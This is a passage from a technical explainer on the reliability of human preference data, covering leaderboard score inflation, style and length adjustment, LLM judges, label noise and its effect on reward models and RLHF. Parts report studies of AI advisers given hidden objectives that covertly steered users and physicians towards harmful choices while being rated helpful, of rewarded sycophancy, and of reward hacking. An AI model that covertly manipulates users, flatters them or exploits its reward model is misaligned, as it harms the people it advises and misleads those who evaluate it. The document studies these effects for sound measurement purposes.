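The inflated list guarantees less than a rank confidence set. It only has to be stable under small changes to the votes collected, so biased votes can still produce a stable list. Choosing ε is harder for Bradley-Terry scores than for vote shares, because the effect of one vote depends on which models it compared. Liang and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over many random resamples of the data, which limits how far any one vote can move them.

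### Picking the best of several private entries

Lucky votes can also shape a ranking before publication, when a developer enters several versions of a model in private and publishes only the one with the highest score. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 Elo points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average, because the largest of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The published error bar doesn't correct this, since it is centred on the inflated score.

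| Equally good versions entered | Average inflation at about 1,200 votes each (standard error 10) | Average inflation at about 3,000 votes each (standard error 6.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 12 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

If the versions differ, part of the gain is real. Suppose their true scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring of ten versions then scores about 22 points above the average version, and about 11 of those points are real and 11 are luck.

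*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined how developers used private entries on Chatbot Arena. It covers about two million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard. The research team found 27 private entries from Meta in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, ten from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

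To see how much a developer could gain from private testing, the researchers entered Aya-Vision-8B twice without telling the organisers. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

In its published reply, Arena pointed out that the intervals for the identical copies overlap. They do, and the 17-point gap is ordinary noise, a little over one standard error of the difference. But the objection to selection still stands, because a developer who may publish either score will publish the higher one, 1,069. For two identical entries with these error bars, the higher score would be about 6 points too high on average.

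The two sides disagree more sharply about the effect of entering many versions of a model. In the study's simulation, entering 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, but the summary at the start of the same section gives about 100 points for ten. Arena replied that the original plot showed only random numbers drawn around 1,200 with an arbitrary spread. Its own analysis put the inflation at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that 50 identical entries produced negligible differences and that the true effect is at most a tenth of the claimed size. The study now describes a simulation that generates votes and fits Bradley-Terry scores to them.

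Arena's 11 points are close to the 14 in the table, and ties would lower the table's figure. For 20 versions to gain 50 points, their measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, four times the error that remains after 3,000 votes, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between versions or from much smaller samples. Arena regards finding the best version as a proper use of a benchmark, which is reasonable for the real part of the gain. The part due to luck is small compared with the claimed gains, but 11 points is still more than most gaps between neighbours in the 45-model Arena release.

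*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing every score, including those of private entries, and limiting how many versions a developer may test at once, for example to three. Arena disputes that it favoured large companies. It says its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may enter as many versions as capacity allows. But it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes after release.

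Private entries also give developers more of the leaderboard's prompts. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 30% combined. In one experiment, they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an LLM judge and no human votes, so the experiment can't show how much the model would have gained on the leaderboard itself.

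Fresh votes reduce the inflation from selection only slowly if the score also counts the earlier votes. If 3,000 private votes leave a score 11 points too high, adding 2,000 fresh votes still leaves it about 7 points too high, and it takes 27,000 to bring the error down to about one point. A score based only on the fresh votes has no such bias, but with 2,000 votes its standard error would be about 8 points, compared with 5 for all 5,000.

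## Checking that the ranking measures preference and not length, style or flattery

A ranking can be precise and stable but still wrong, because more votes don't remove a bias that pulls every vote in the same direction. Suppose models A and B give equally good answers, but A's answers are longer, and raters' liking for length adds 0.2 to A's log-odds. A then wins 55% of comparisons, a lead of 35 Elo points. After 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for that lead runs from −34 to 103 points and includes a tie. After 10,000, it runs from 28 to 42. Producing a tie would then require removing nearly 1,000 of A's wins, so the ranking would also pass the data-dropping check.

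### Adding side features to the fit

The standard check adds terms for the suspected features to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = a − b + γ × (difference in length) + δ

As before, a and b are the models' scores. The number γ measures how much a difference in length changes the odds, and δ is the advantage an answer gets from appearing on the left. Headings, list items and bold text can each have a term like the one for length. The analyst estimates the scores and all these terms together, then compares the models' ranking with and without the extra terms.

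Suppose A and B meet in 1,000 comparisons, and A writes the longer answer in 800 of them.

| Whose answer is longer | Comparisons | A's wins | A's share | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 800 | 480 | 60% | 0.405 |
| B's | 200 | 70 | 35% | −0.619 |
| Total | 1,000 | 550 | 55% | 0.201 |

Without a length term, A leads by 35 Elo points. The analyst adds one by coding the length difference as +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is. This example assumes that the side an answer appears on doesn't matter. The fit must then satisfy (a − b) + γ = 0.405 and (a − b) − γ = −0.619, which gives a − b = −0.107 and γ = 0.512. With the length term, B leads by 19 points, and between two equal models the longer answer would win about 63% of the time.

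The adjusted lead has a standard error of 14 points, compared with 11 for the raw lead, because the adjustment relies heavily on the 200 comparisons in which B wrote more. The interval for B's adjusted lead runs from −9 to 47. Length could therefore explain all of A's raw lead, but the votes don't establish that B is better. If A had written the longer answer every time, these data could not have separated the effect of length from that of quality.

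The result also depends on how the analyst measures the difference in length. Arena divides the difference in tokens by the total, so 300 tokens against 100 counts the same as 1,500 against 500. Other analysts use the plain difference, which makes the second gap five times as large. The measurements should cover only the text the rater had seen when voting, because some conversations continue afterward. In a French collection of votes, 11% did.

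### When longer answers are also better

The 1,000 comparisons fit a second explanation equally well. Suppose raters don't care about length, but A sometimes skips a step that the user needs. Its complete answers are longer and tend to win, while its incomplete ones are shorter and tend to lose. This could produce the same counts, but adjusting for length would then remove the credit A earned for completeness and wrongly put B ahead.

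An adjusted ranking estimates which model raters would prefer if all answers had the same length and formatting. This helps a developer who wants to know whether a new version improved in substance, but it is less useful to someone choosing a model, who will get its answers at their usual length. The adjustment can also remove too little, because the effect of any feature the analyst didn't measure, such as a confident tone, stays in the model's score.

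To test whether raters favor length itself, whoever collects the rankings can pad 200 answers without adding information and ask raters to choose between the original and padded version of each. Raters favor length if they pick the padded version clearly more than half the time, allowing for a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The same design works for added bold text or a sentence of praise. It doesn't show how much such preferences affected a particular leaderboard.

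### What the adjustment changes on real leaderboards

Chatbot Arena introduced this adjustment, which it calls style control, in 2024. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applied the same method and found that length mattered more than any formatting feature. Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Zilinskas works there. The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature raises the odds of winning, after controlling for which models wrote the answers.

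| Feature | On its own | With the other four | With length and language features too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| List items | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The estimates shrink because answers with headings also tend to have lists, bold text and more words, so testing one feature alone also picks up the effects of the others. Length raised the odds by 8.3% in the full fit. Vocabulary variety, measured as the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50, raised them by 16.8%. Varied vocabulary is probably not a pure distortion, since an answer that covers more material needs more distinct words.

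Adjusting for the five formatting features moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. The scores before and after still had a correlation of 0.985, so the large moves partly reflect how close the models' scores were. The full adjustment moved 36 models by at least ten places but hardly improved predictions of the votes. It predicted 64.2% of them correctly, compared with 63.5% for formatting alone, even though the researchers tested it on the same votes they had used to fit it. Comparisons with outside tests of ability did not show that the adjusted rankings measure capability more accurately. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both rankings and treating the gap between them as a measure of how sensitive the ranking is to the adjustment.

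Length was more strongly linked to winning in a smaller experiment. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI systems each trained an assistant from the same base model, and visitors to a conference and a website compared the assistants' answers. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. NVIDIA's own version of the model scored 1,182 and the best of the ten scored 1,161, but after controlling for style the two were one point apart.

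The trained systems then received the votes on their own assistants and had three more days to improve them. The assistant that gained most narrowed its style-adjusted gap to NVIDIA's version from 207 points to 35, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. A 61-token answer is often too short to be useful, so much of that gain may be real. But the adjustment assumes that the log-odds change linearly with the measured length difference, and it may correct poorly for differences this large.

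The estimates also varied between the two rounds of voting. The coefficient for bold text fell from 0.22 to −0.01, and the one for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39. With 795 votes in one round and 1,096 in the other, there were too few to tell which of several overlapping features mattered. About a thousand votes are enough to check whether style as a whole changes the ranking, but not to interpret the separate coefficients.

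### Substance and flattery in Prolific's data

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a 2026 post, reports a larger study that points the other way on length. Participants talk to two anonymous models about a subject of their choice, compare them on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics, and then pick an overall winner. Through June 2026, the study covered 51 models, 50,769 decisive votes and 23,707 people in Britain and the United States. Prolific sells rater recruitment, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary raters judge well. It published the findings itself and does not release the conversations, so outsiders can't check how it scored them.

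Prolific used LLM-judged measures of each conversation to sort the wins. In one group, the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering. In the other, the less effective answer won and was longer or more flattering. The first group was 2.49 times as large as the second (95% interval 2.39 to 2.60). Prolific concludes that people favor effectiveness over length or flattery by about 2.5 to 1.

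That ratio leaves out most of the votes. The post also reports that the share of contests decided on surface features has risen from 6.6% towards 9%, while the first group's lead has narrowed from about 10 percentage points to 6. If these figures count the same wins, the two groups together make up only about a quarter of the votes, and the recent ratio is closer to 15 to 9, or 1.7 to 1.

More verbose answers won slightly less often in this study, with 4% lower odds per standard deviation of verbosity after accounting for the models' overall strength. This may not contradict the French and conference results, because those studies counted tokens, while the LLM-judged verbosity score used here probably measures excess words. Prolific's participants complained of "walls of text" from models whose thoroughness they also praised, and a token count treats both as length.

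Sycophancy, meaning praise or agreement that the facts don't justify, did win votes. When Prolific pooled all the votes, an answer that was one standard deviation more sycophantic had 33% higher odds of winning. After accounting for model strength, the figure fell to 12%, with an interval from 10% to 15%. In an otherwise even comparison, the more sycophantic answer would therefore win about 53% of the time, compared with 57% on the pooled estimate. The pooled estimate is higher because it mixes the effect of sycophancy with differences between models.

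Prolific attributes the larger pooled effect to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. But weak models lose more often, so their sycophancy would make flattery look less rewarding in the pooled data. The pooled effect can exceed the within-model effect only if stronger models are more sycophantic on average or the scores are faulty. The 12% figure is safer because it doesn't depend on the explanation.

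Adjusting the scores for sycophancy, length and unjustified confidence hardly changed Prolific's ranking. The adjusted and unadjusted rankings had a correlation of 0.99, although Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 5th to 10th. A leaderboard can't reveal flattery that all models share equally, because it shows only their relative positions.

Independent evidence also suggests that people reward agreement. Cheng and colleagues (2026), writing in *Science*, found that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did when responding to requests for personal advice. In experiments, participants who discussed real conflicts in their lives with a sycophantic AI model became more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the conflict, and more eager to keep using the model. Ratings collected after such conversations would probably favour the sycophantic model, even though it had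 served the participants worse.

Separate questions about style and substance may not help much, because raters tend to answer all of them from one overall impression. In Prolific's data, a single factor explained 65% of the variation across the five ratings. Choosing raters by demographic group doesn't solve this either. Prolific says that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1% of how people judge. The details support a weak link, but the 1% refers only to how much raters write in optional comments. Small differences between groups can still add up in a ranking, and some models placed three to four positions higher in one country than in the other.

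### Advisers that mislead and still seem helpful

Even sincere, attentive raters can be wrong about which answer helped them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 233 people. *PNAS* published the study in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*. Each participant worked through three hypothetical decisions, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Every decision had one option designed to be best and three designed to be harmful in some way. Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

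All the advisers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral one had instructions to serve the user. Another had a hidden objective that awarded 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the best option. The last had the same objective and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. In the emotional scenarios, 42.3% of decisions shifted towards a harmful option when the adviser had the hidden objective, 41.5% when it also had the tactics and 12.8% when it was neutral. In the financial scenarios, the rates were about 60% for the misaligned advisers. The preprint gives conflicting figures for the neutral adviser in those scenarios, 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results.

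Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a summary of the journal version, gives the share of participants who called each adviser helpful.

| Adviser | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden objective | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

For emotional decisions, ratings of the neutral adviser and the one with a hidden objective were less than one point apart. With roughly 39 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference was about 15 points, so the study can't show that the two were equally well liked. It does show that most people called a harmful adviser helpful. The ratings carried some information, since the misaligned advisers were rated lower for purchases. In those decisions, without being asked, 13.2% of participants mentioned signs of an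 ulterior motive when the adviser had a hidden objective, and 28.9% did when it also used the added tactics.

Each participant in the experiment met one adviser, while a rater in a preference comparison who saw neutral and misaligned advice side by side might notice the difference. The researchers also sorted the free-text replies into "helpful" and "not helpful" themselves, and the decisions were hypothetical. The results apply most directly to products that collect a thumbs-up after a conversation.

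Expert raters may not be much better at noticing when an AI misleads them. In the preprint *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave 225 physicians an AI assistant that either supported correct treatment or secretly steered them towards harmful options. The share of harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and clinical experience gave no clear protection.

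Adjusting for length or formatting would not correct this kind of error. Researchers can detect it with comparisons where someone has independently established which answer is better, for example by checking the facts or following up on the outcome. If raters often choose the worse answer in these comparisons, the ranking reflects what pleases them at the time of the vote.

### Position effects

Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that voters in the French arena favoured one side of the screen. The answer labelled A won 49.94% of the time, and there were enough votes to rule out an average advantage of more than about 0.3 percentage points. But they link the even split to the balanced construction of the released data. If the balancing reassigned labels after people had voted, it would have hidden any preference for one side.

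An LLM judge reads both answers in one prompt and may favour one because of its position. One judge can make every choice in a ranking, so its bias doesn't average out as the differing biases of many people might. Showing every pair in both orders addresses this, and the same swap is used to test whether a human rater makes the same choice twice. Suppose a judge compares A and B on 1,000 prompts, once in each order.

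| The judge's two verdicts | Prompts |
|---|---|
| A both times | 400 |
| B both times | 300 |
| Whichever answer came first | 250 |
| Whichever answer came second | 50 |

A wins 65% of comparisons when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. A developer who always listed A first would report a lead of 108 Elo points, and one who always listed it second would report a deficit of 35. Including the position term δ in the fit gives A a 36-point lead. Counting the 300 order-dependent prompts, almost a third of the total, as ties gives A 55%, or about the same lead. Shuffling the order would hide how many prompts were order-dependent.

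*OSCAR* (2026) proposes a correction for order in AI rankings and uses human votes as a reference. It fits Bradley-Terry scores to 1,689 human votes from MT-Bench and keeps those votes out of the LLM judge's own fit. A correction tuned on the human votes would match them partly by construction.

### The alternative annotator test

After controlling the order effect, a collector still has to decide whether an LLM judge can replace human raters. Agreement rates don't settle this, because there is no obvious cut-off. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead compares the judge with individual raters. The test needs at least three people who have judged the same 50 to 100 items.

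The procedure leaves out one rater at a time and uses the others as the reference. On each item, the analyst checks whether the judge or the omitted rater agrees better with the remaining raters, and credits both if they tie. The judge is allowed to do slightly worse than the omitted rater because it is cheaper and faster, and the analyst sets the size of this allowance, ε, in advance. Suggested values range from 0.1 when the raters are crowd workers to 0.2 when they are experts. The judge passes the test if it does significantly better than this reduced standard against at least half of the raters, after correcting for multiple tests.

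For example, suppose three raters and an LLM judge each label 100 pairs, and the analyst leaves out the first rater. The judge and the omitted rater make the same choice on 70 pairs, so both get credit. They differ on the other 30. On 10 of those, the two remaining raters disagree with each other, so the judge and the omitted rater both get credit again. On the last 20, the remaining raters agree with each other, siding with the judge on 8 and with the omitted rater on 12. The judge therefore gets credit on 88 pairs and the omitted rater on 92.

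The judge is 4 points behind, with a standard error of about 4.5 points. If the allowance ε is 20 points, it clearly passes against this rater. If ε is 10, it is only 1.3 standard errors inside the limit and fails at the usual 5% level. Anyone who reports a pass should therefore state ε. A larger sample would shrink the standard error, which would help a judge that is truly close to human level.

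Calderon and colleagues tried six language models with four ways of prompting on ten data sets, each with 3 to 13 human annotators. On nine of the ten, at least one combination passed. Trying up to 24 combinations gives some of them a chance to pass by luck, which weakens this result. A collector should choose the model and prompt first and then test them on new items. The models date from 2024 and earlier, so newer ones may do better.

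The test measures closeness to other raters, so a judge that shares their taste for long or flattering answers can pass. That taste may even help it pass if the omitted rater does not share it. A judge can also match people on the tested items but fail to match them on other subjects or longer answers. The items should therefore come from the same mix of prompts as the ranking and include some pairs in which the worse answer is longer or more flattering.

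## How noisy comparisons affect the trained model

Errors that remain in the comparisons pass into the reward model, and from there into the language model trained with it. Random errors mostly increase the amount of data needed, but systematic errors teach the reward model to rank responses incorrectly, and training can turn a slight bias into a strong tendency in the language model.

### Random flips

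Suppose a share p of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and a share e of the labels flip at random, so that the data set records the loser as the winner. A's recorded share of wins is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

The flips multiply A's distance from an even split by 1 − 2e. If e is below one half, the preferred answer keeps its majority on every pair, but its smaller lead is harder to tell from a tie. Sampling noise falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a lead 0.6 times as large takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many comparisons to detect.

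| Labels flipped | Recorded share if 60% prefer A | Comparisons needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 1 |
| 10% | 58% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 56% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 54% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 52% | 25 |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

Flipped labels shrink large score gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. If 20% of labels are flipped, a pair that splits 60 to 40 keeps 60% of its gap, while a pair that splits 90 to 10 keeps only 48%. The flipped data therefore no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, even if the raters' real preferences do.

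### Errors that lean one way

Suppose 45% of raters prefer answer A to a shorter answer B, but one in five of those who prefer B picks A because it looks more thorough. A's recorded share is then 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55, or 56%, which puts it ahead of B even though only 11% of the labels are wrong. If 11% of the labels had instead been flipped at random, A would have received about 46% and stayed behind.

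With this habit, a longer answer will appear to win if more than 37.5% of raters actually prefer it. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) proves that enough comparisons per pair can make sampling noise as small as desired, but that corrupted results on some pairs can badly reorder the ranking no matter how many comparisons there are.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's public preference data after flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were flipped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were flipped for one with two billion. The formula above predicts halving at 25% for close pairs and at about 15% for pairs that split 95 to 5, so the smaller model roughly matched the prediction and the larger one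 tolerated more flipped labels than predicted.

Accuracy on held-out pairs hardly changed at first. In the smaller model it dropped by 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips and was still above 61% at 30%. Wu takes this as a sign that the usual test misses corruption. A milder reading is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, which random flips preserve when data are plentiful. But the model trained with 10% flips reversed the clean model's order on 11% of test pairs, and the one trained with 30% flips reversed it on 20%, though some of those reversals are ordinary variation between training runs.

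Noisier labels also strengthened the correlation between an answer's length and its reward, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels flipped.

In other runs, Wu flipped every label on either the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps or the 30% with the narrowest. Flipping the narrow pairs did far more damage. The resulting model reversed the clean model's order on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the wide pairs were flipped. This is odd because labels on near-ties are close to random, so reversing them should matter little. The result should be replicated before anyone plans data collection around it.

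Graded labels, which record how much better one answer is, seem to tolerate noise about as well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 84.3% on the RewardBench test with clean labels and 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random. With systematically shifted labels, it scored between 80.8% and 84.6%. A shift unrelated to an answer's content leaves the order largely intact, unlike the habit of favouring long answers in the length example.

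Sun and colleagues ran the largest experiment, with more than 12,000 training setups. An existing reward model simulated the rater and made more mistakes on close pairs, with error rates from 5% to 38%. The researchers compared the usual Bradley-Terry reward model with a classifier that looks at one answer at a time and predicts whether it was chosen or rejected. To test each model, they had a language model write 500 answers to a prompt, let the trained reward model pick one, and scored the pick with the reward model that had supplied the labels.

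Bradley-Terry did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased. At moderate error rates, the classifiers did better at every data size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Comparing answers to different prompts also helped, mainly when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality. These were small models fitted to existing text representations, and the same reward model acted as both rater and judge, so the 10% boundary may differ for human labels and full-size reward models.

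### From the reward model to the language model

Training a language model to earn high rewards also favours answers that the reward model overrates. The simplest case is picking the highest-scoring of several answers, as in the last experiment. Suppose the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors have a variance of 0.5. The highest of ten scores averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so picking that answer raises true quality by an average of 1.54/√1.5, or 1.26. If 20% of the training labels flip, the error variance grows 2.8 times, to 1.39, and the gain falls to 1.54/√2.39, or 1.00. Restoring the original gain takes 2.8 times as many comparisons.

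The selected answer's score can't be used to detect this loss. It rises with the number of candidates even if the scores are random, because adding candidates never lowers the maximum. Wu tested this with 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, measuring real gain with the reward model trained on unflipped labels rather than with human judges. The real gain shrank as the share of flipped labels rose and was gone at 50%, but every reward model's own scores kept rising as candidates were added. Held-out accuracy also drops to chance at 50%, so an ordinary check would have caught that case.

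Reinforcement learning can do more damage than using the reward model to pick from a list of answers, because it moves the language model towards answers unlike those in the comparisons, and the reward model's errors may be larger on such answers. Wu describes a 2023 finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that the measured reward eventually diverges from the true reward as optimisation continues. Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking.

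The size of the effect on a language model depends on β, the setting that penalises drift from the starting model. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the result of perfect training with RLHF or DPO:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β = 0.1 and p = 60%, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. With 20% of labels flipped, p falls to 56% and the factor is only about 11. If the starting model was 30 times as likely to write B as A, training on clean labels makes A more likely than B, but training on the noisy labels does not. Random flips can therefore change which answer the language model is more likely to write, even though they preserve the order of the rewards.

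The same formula amplifies rater bias. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely before training, but the longer one gets 55% of the votes because raters like length. The factor is (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, or 7.4, so when the trained model writes one of the two answers, it writes the longer one 88% of the time. Wu cites a 2026 analysis by Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia in which RLHF amplifies sycophancy in a similar way when the raters' labels favour it.

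Real training falls well short of this ideal. Chen and colleagues tested preference-trained models of the time, such as Llama 2 7B Chat. Most gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one on fewer than 60% of pairs. On one validation set, four models reached 53–54% after an adjustment for length, while the formula implied typical figures of 73–98%.

They also trained small models with DPO and found that by the point of lowest validation loss, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs had changed order. The loss on a pair starts at 0.69. If the starting model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 10 higher, the loss must fall to 0.31 before the order changes, or to 0.007 if the difference is 50. The log-probabilities of long answers can easily differ by that much.

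This finding is less damning than the paper's title suggests. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, because in their experiments it rose along with the win rate early in training but kept rising after the win rate began to fall. Reward accuracy, used for example in *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), instead measures how often training raises the chosen answer's log-probability more than the rejected answer's, which can happen without changing which answer is more probable.

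### Differences between training runs

Two models trained on identical comparisons can still differ because training starts from random values and processes the data in random order. A number called the seed sets both. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found that the variance in the rewards they gave the same answer averaged above 4, which is a standard deviation of about 2. When two answers' scores differ by 2, a reward model predicts odds of more than 7 to 1 that people will prefer the higher-scoring one. Some of the variation is harmless because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences, so the paper also examined the gaps between the scores of accepted and rejected answers.

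Repeating a training run with only the random seed changed shows how large a difference between two training methods could arise by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variance between such runs was roughly twice the sampling variance, though it studied fine-tuning on text, not preference data. If the two sources of variance are independent, an error bar that includes both is about 1.7 times as wide as one based on sampling alone.

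Results can vary even more between reinforcement learning runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives by how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its reasoning, measured as a gap. Three runs with the first objective gave gaps of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and three with the second gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The second objective's average is 0.056 higher, but that is only about one standard error, and either objective could have looked better if each had been run only once.

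### Checks on the trained model

Held-out accuracy means little without the noise ceiling for comparison. If the ceiling is 75%, a reward model that matches 70% of single held-out labels matches the general preference on 90% of pairs, by the same calculation as for GDPval's grader. Small losses are hard to detect from held-out accuracy. With about 8,500 test pairs, as in Wu's experiment, each accuracy figure has a standard error of 0.5 points, so a drop of 0.9 points could be due to chance. A paired test on the same items is more sensitive and detected 20% flips every time, but it requires a model known to be clean. If the test labels come from the same raters as the training labels, a model that learns their biases also scores higher.

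A calibration check sorts held-out pairs by the reward model's confidence and compares its predictions with the results. If the model gives its favoured answers an average 85% chance of winning across 500 pairs, but they win only 70%, with a standard error of 2 points, it is clearly overconfident, probably because it has memorised errors in its training labels. Multiplying every score gap by 0.49 would bring 85% down to 70% without changing how the answers are ranked. The check can't detect label flips that affect the training and test data equally, because the model's predictions then match the noisy test labels.

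Retraining a model shows how much its results depend on the random seed and on the sample of comparisons. A test can use at least five copies trained with different seeds on the same comparisons, then five more trained on comparisons resampled by whole raters or prompts. If the copies often disagree about which answer in a pair is better, their scores for that pair are unreliable. Disagreement that appears only after resampling comes from the data, and more comparisons should reduce it.

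The final language model also needs to be trained more than once. Suppose a developer trains it five times and raters compare each version with the old model 2,000 times. The new versions win 52%, 55%, 49%, 57% and 53% of comparisons, or 53.2% on average. Pooling all 10,000 votes gives an interval from 52.2% to 54.2%, which excludes a tie but ignores the variation between training runs. Treating each run as one observation gives an interval from 49.4% to 57.0%, which includes a tie. Developers who can't afford five full runs can retrain the reward model, which costs much less, or repeat the experiment with a smaller language model.

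New human comparisons of the final model are the best test of whether it has exploited errors in the reward model. They should use new prompts and raters who didn't label the training data. About 800 votes give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. Testing several versions saved during training is even more useful, because if the reward keeps rising while the human win rate falls, the language model is exploiting the reward model. This check doesn't replace the tests for side features, because new raters who share the old raters' preference for length or flattery won't notice when the model exploits it.

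### Remedies and what they discard

Most remedies need information beyond one choice per pair.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it discards or ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Removing suspect labels | Other reward models, or extra votes | Unusual preferences along with the mistakes |
| Weighting raters | Rater identifiers and repeated or shared pairs | Much of the influence of raters who differ from the rest |
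| Noise-corrected loss | An estimate of the flip rate | The difference between error and real disagreement |
| Classifier as reward model | Ordinary labels | Which answers competed with each other |
| Learning preference strength | Several votes per pair, or a reliable sign of strength | Ties |
| Adding ratings | Scores for single answers | Differences in how people use the scale |

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) used eight highly rated reward models to look for suspect labels in Anthropic's collection. On 7% of pairs, none of the eight agreed with the human label, and on another 19%, only one to three did. Three people then re-examined 160 pairs, 40 from each level of agreement. Among the pairs in the 7% group where these people also rejected the original label, the researchers attributed 64% to plain mistakes. Such mistakes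 in that group therefore make up at most 4.6% of the collection, compared with the 26% of labels that looked suspect. Where the three people disagreed with each other, the usual causes were subjective questions and different criteria or thresholds.

The researchers used these findings to build an automatic cleaning method. A Llama 3 8B model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original data. However, GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and a cleaning method that relies on reward models may keep the labels that match automated judgments. New human comparisons would be a better test.

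Asking raters to confirm their choices is a weak filter. Wu had 50 people judge 20 pairs each. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the rejected answer as if the person had chosen it and asked for a reason. Raters did not report the swap in 91% of these cases. The page left out the answer they had actually chosen, which made the swap harder to notice. The experiment also doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

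Weighting raters by reliability loses less information than removing the unreliable ones. On close pairs, the information in a vote is proportional to (1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction of labels the rater flips. A vote from a rater who flips 10% of labels carries 0.64 times as much information as an error-free vote, and a vote from a rater who flips 40% carries 0.04 times as much. If the two give equal numbers of votes, removing the second rater loses 6% of the information, while counting both equally loses about a quarter. The best weights are the log-odds of a correct label, which are 2.2 for the first rater and 0.4 for the second. Estimating each rater's flip rate takes repeated or shared pairs, and if the estimate comes from agreement with others, a rater with consistent but unusual tastes may look careless.

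Rater-specific reward models keep such tastes by fitting separate scores for each person or group. The evidence so far comes mainly from simulations. In the one with 200 simulated people, using more than two groups made the fit worse, probably because each group had fewer votes.

A noise-corrected loss reverses the shrinkage. If the flip rate is e, the true share is (recorded share − e)/(1 − 2e), so a recorded 74% with 20% flips becomes 90%. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) builds a correction of this kind into reward model training. The correction restores the size of the gaps but not the lost precision, so the model still needs 2.8 times as many comparisons. Assuming the wrong flip rate also distorts the result. If the true rate is 10% and the analyst assumes 20%, the correction turns a true share of 90% into an impossible 103%.

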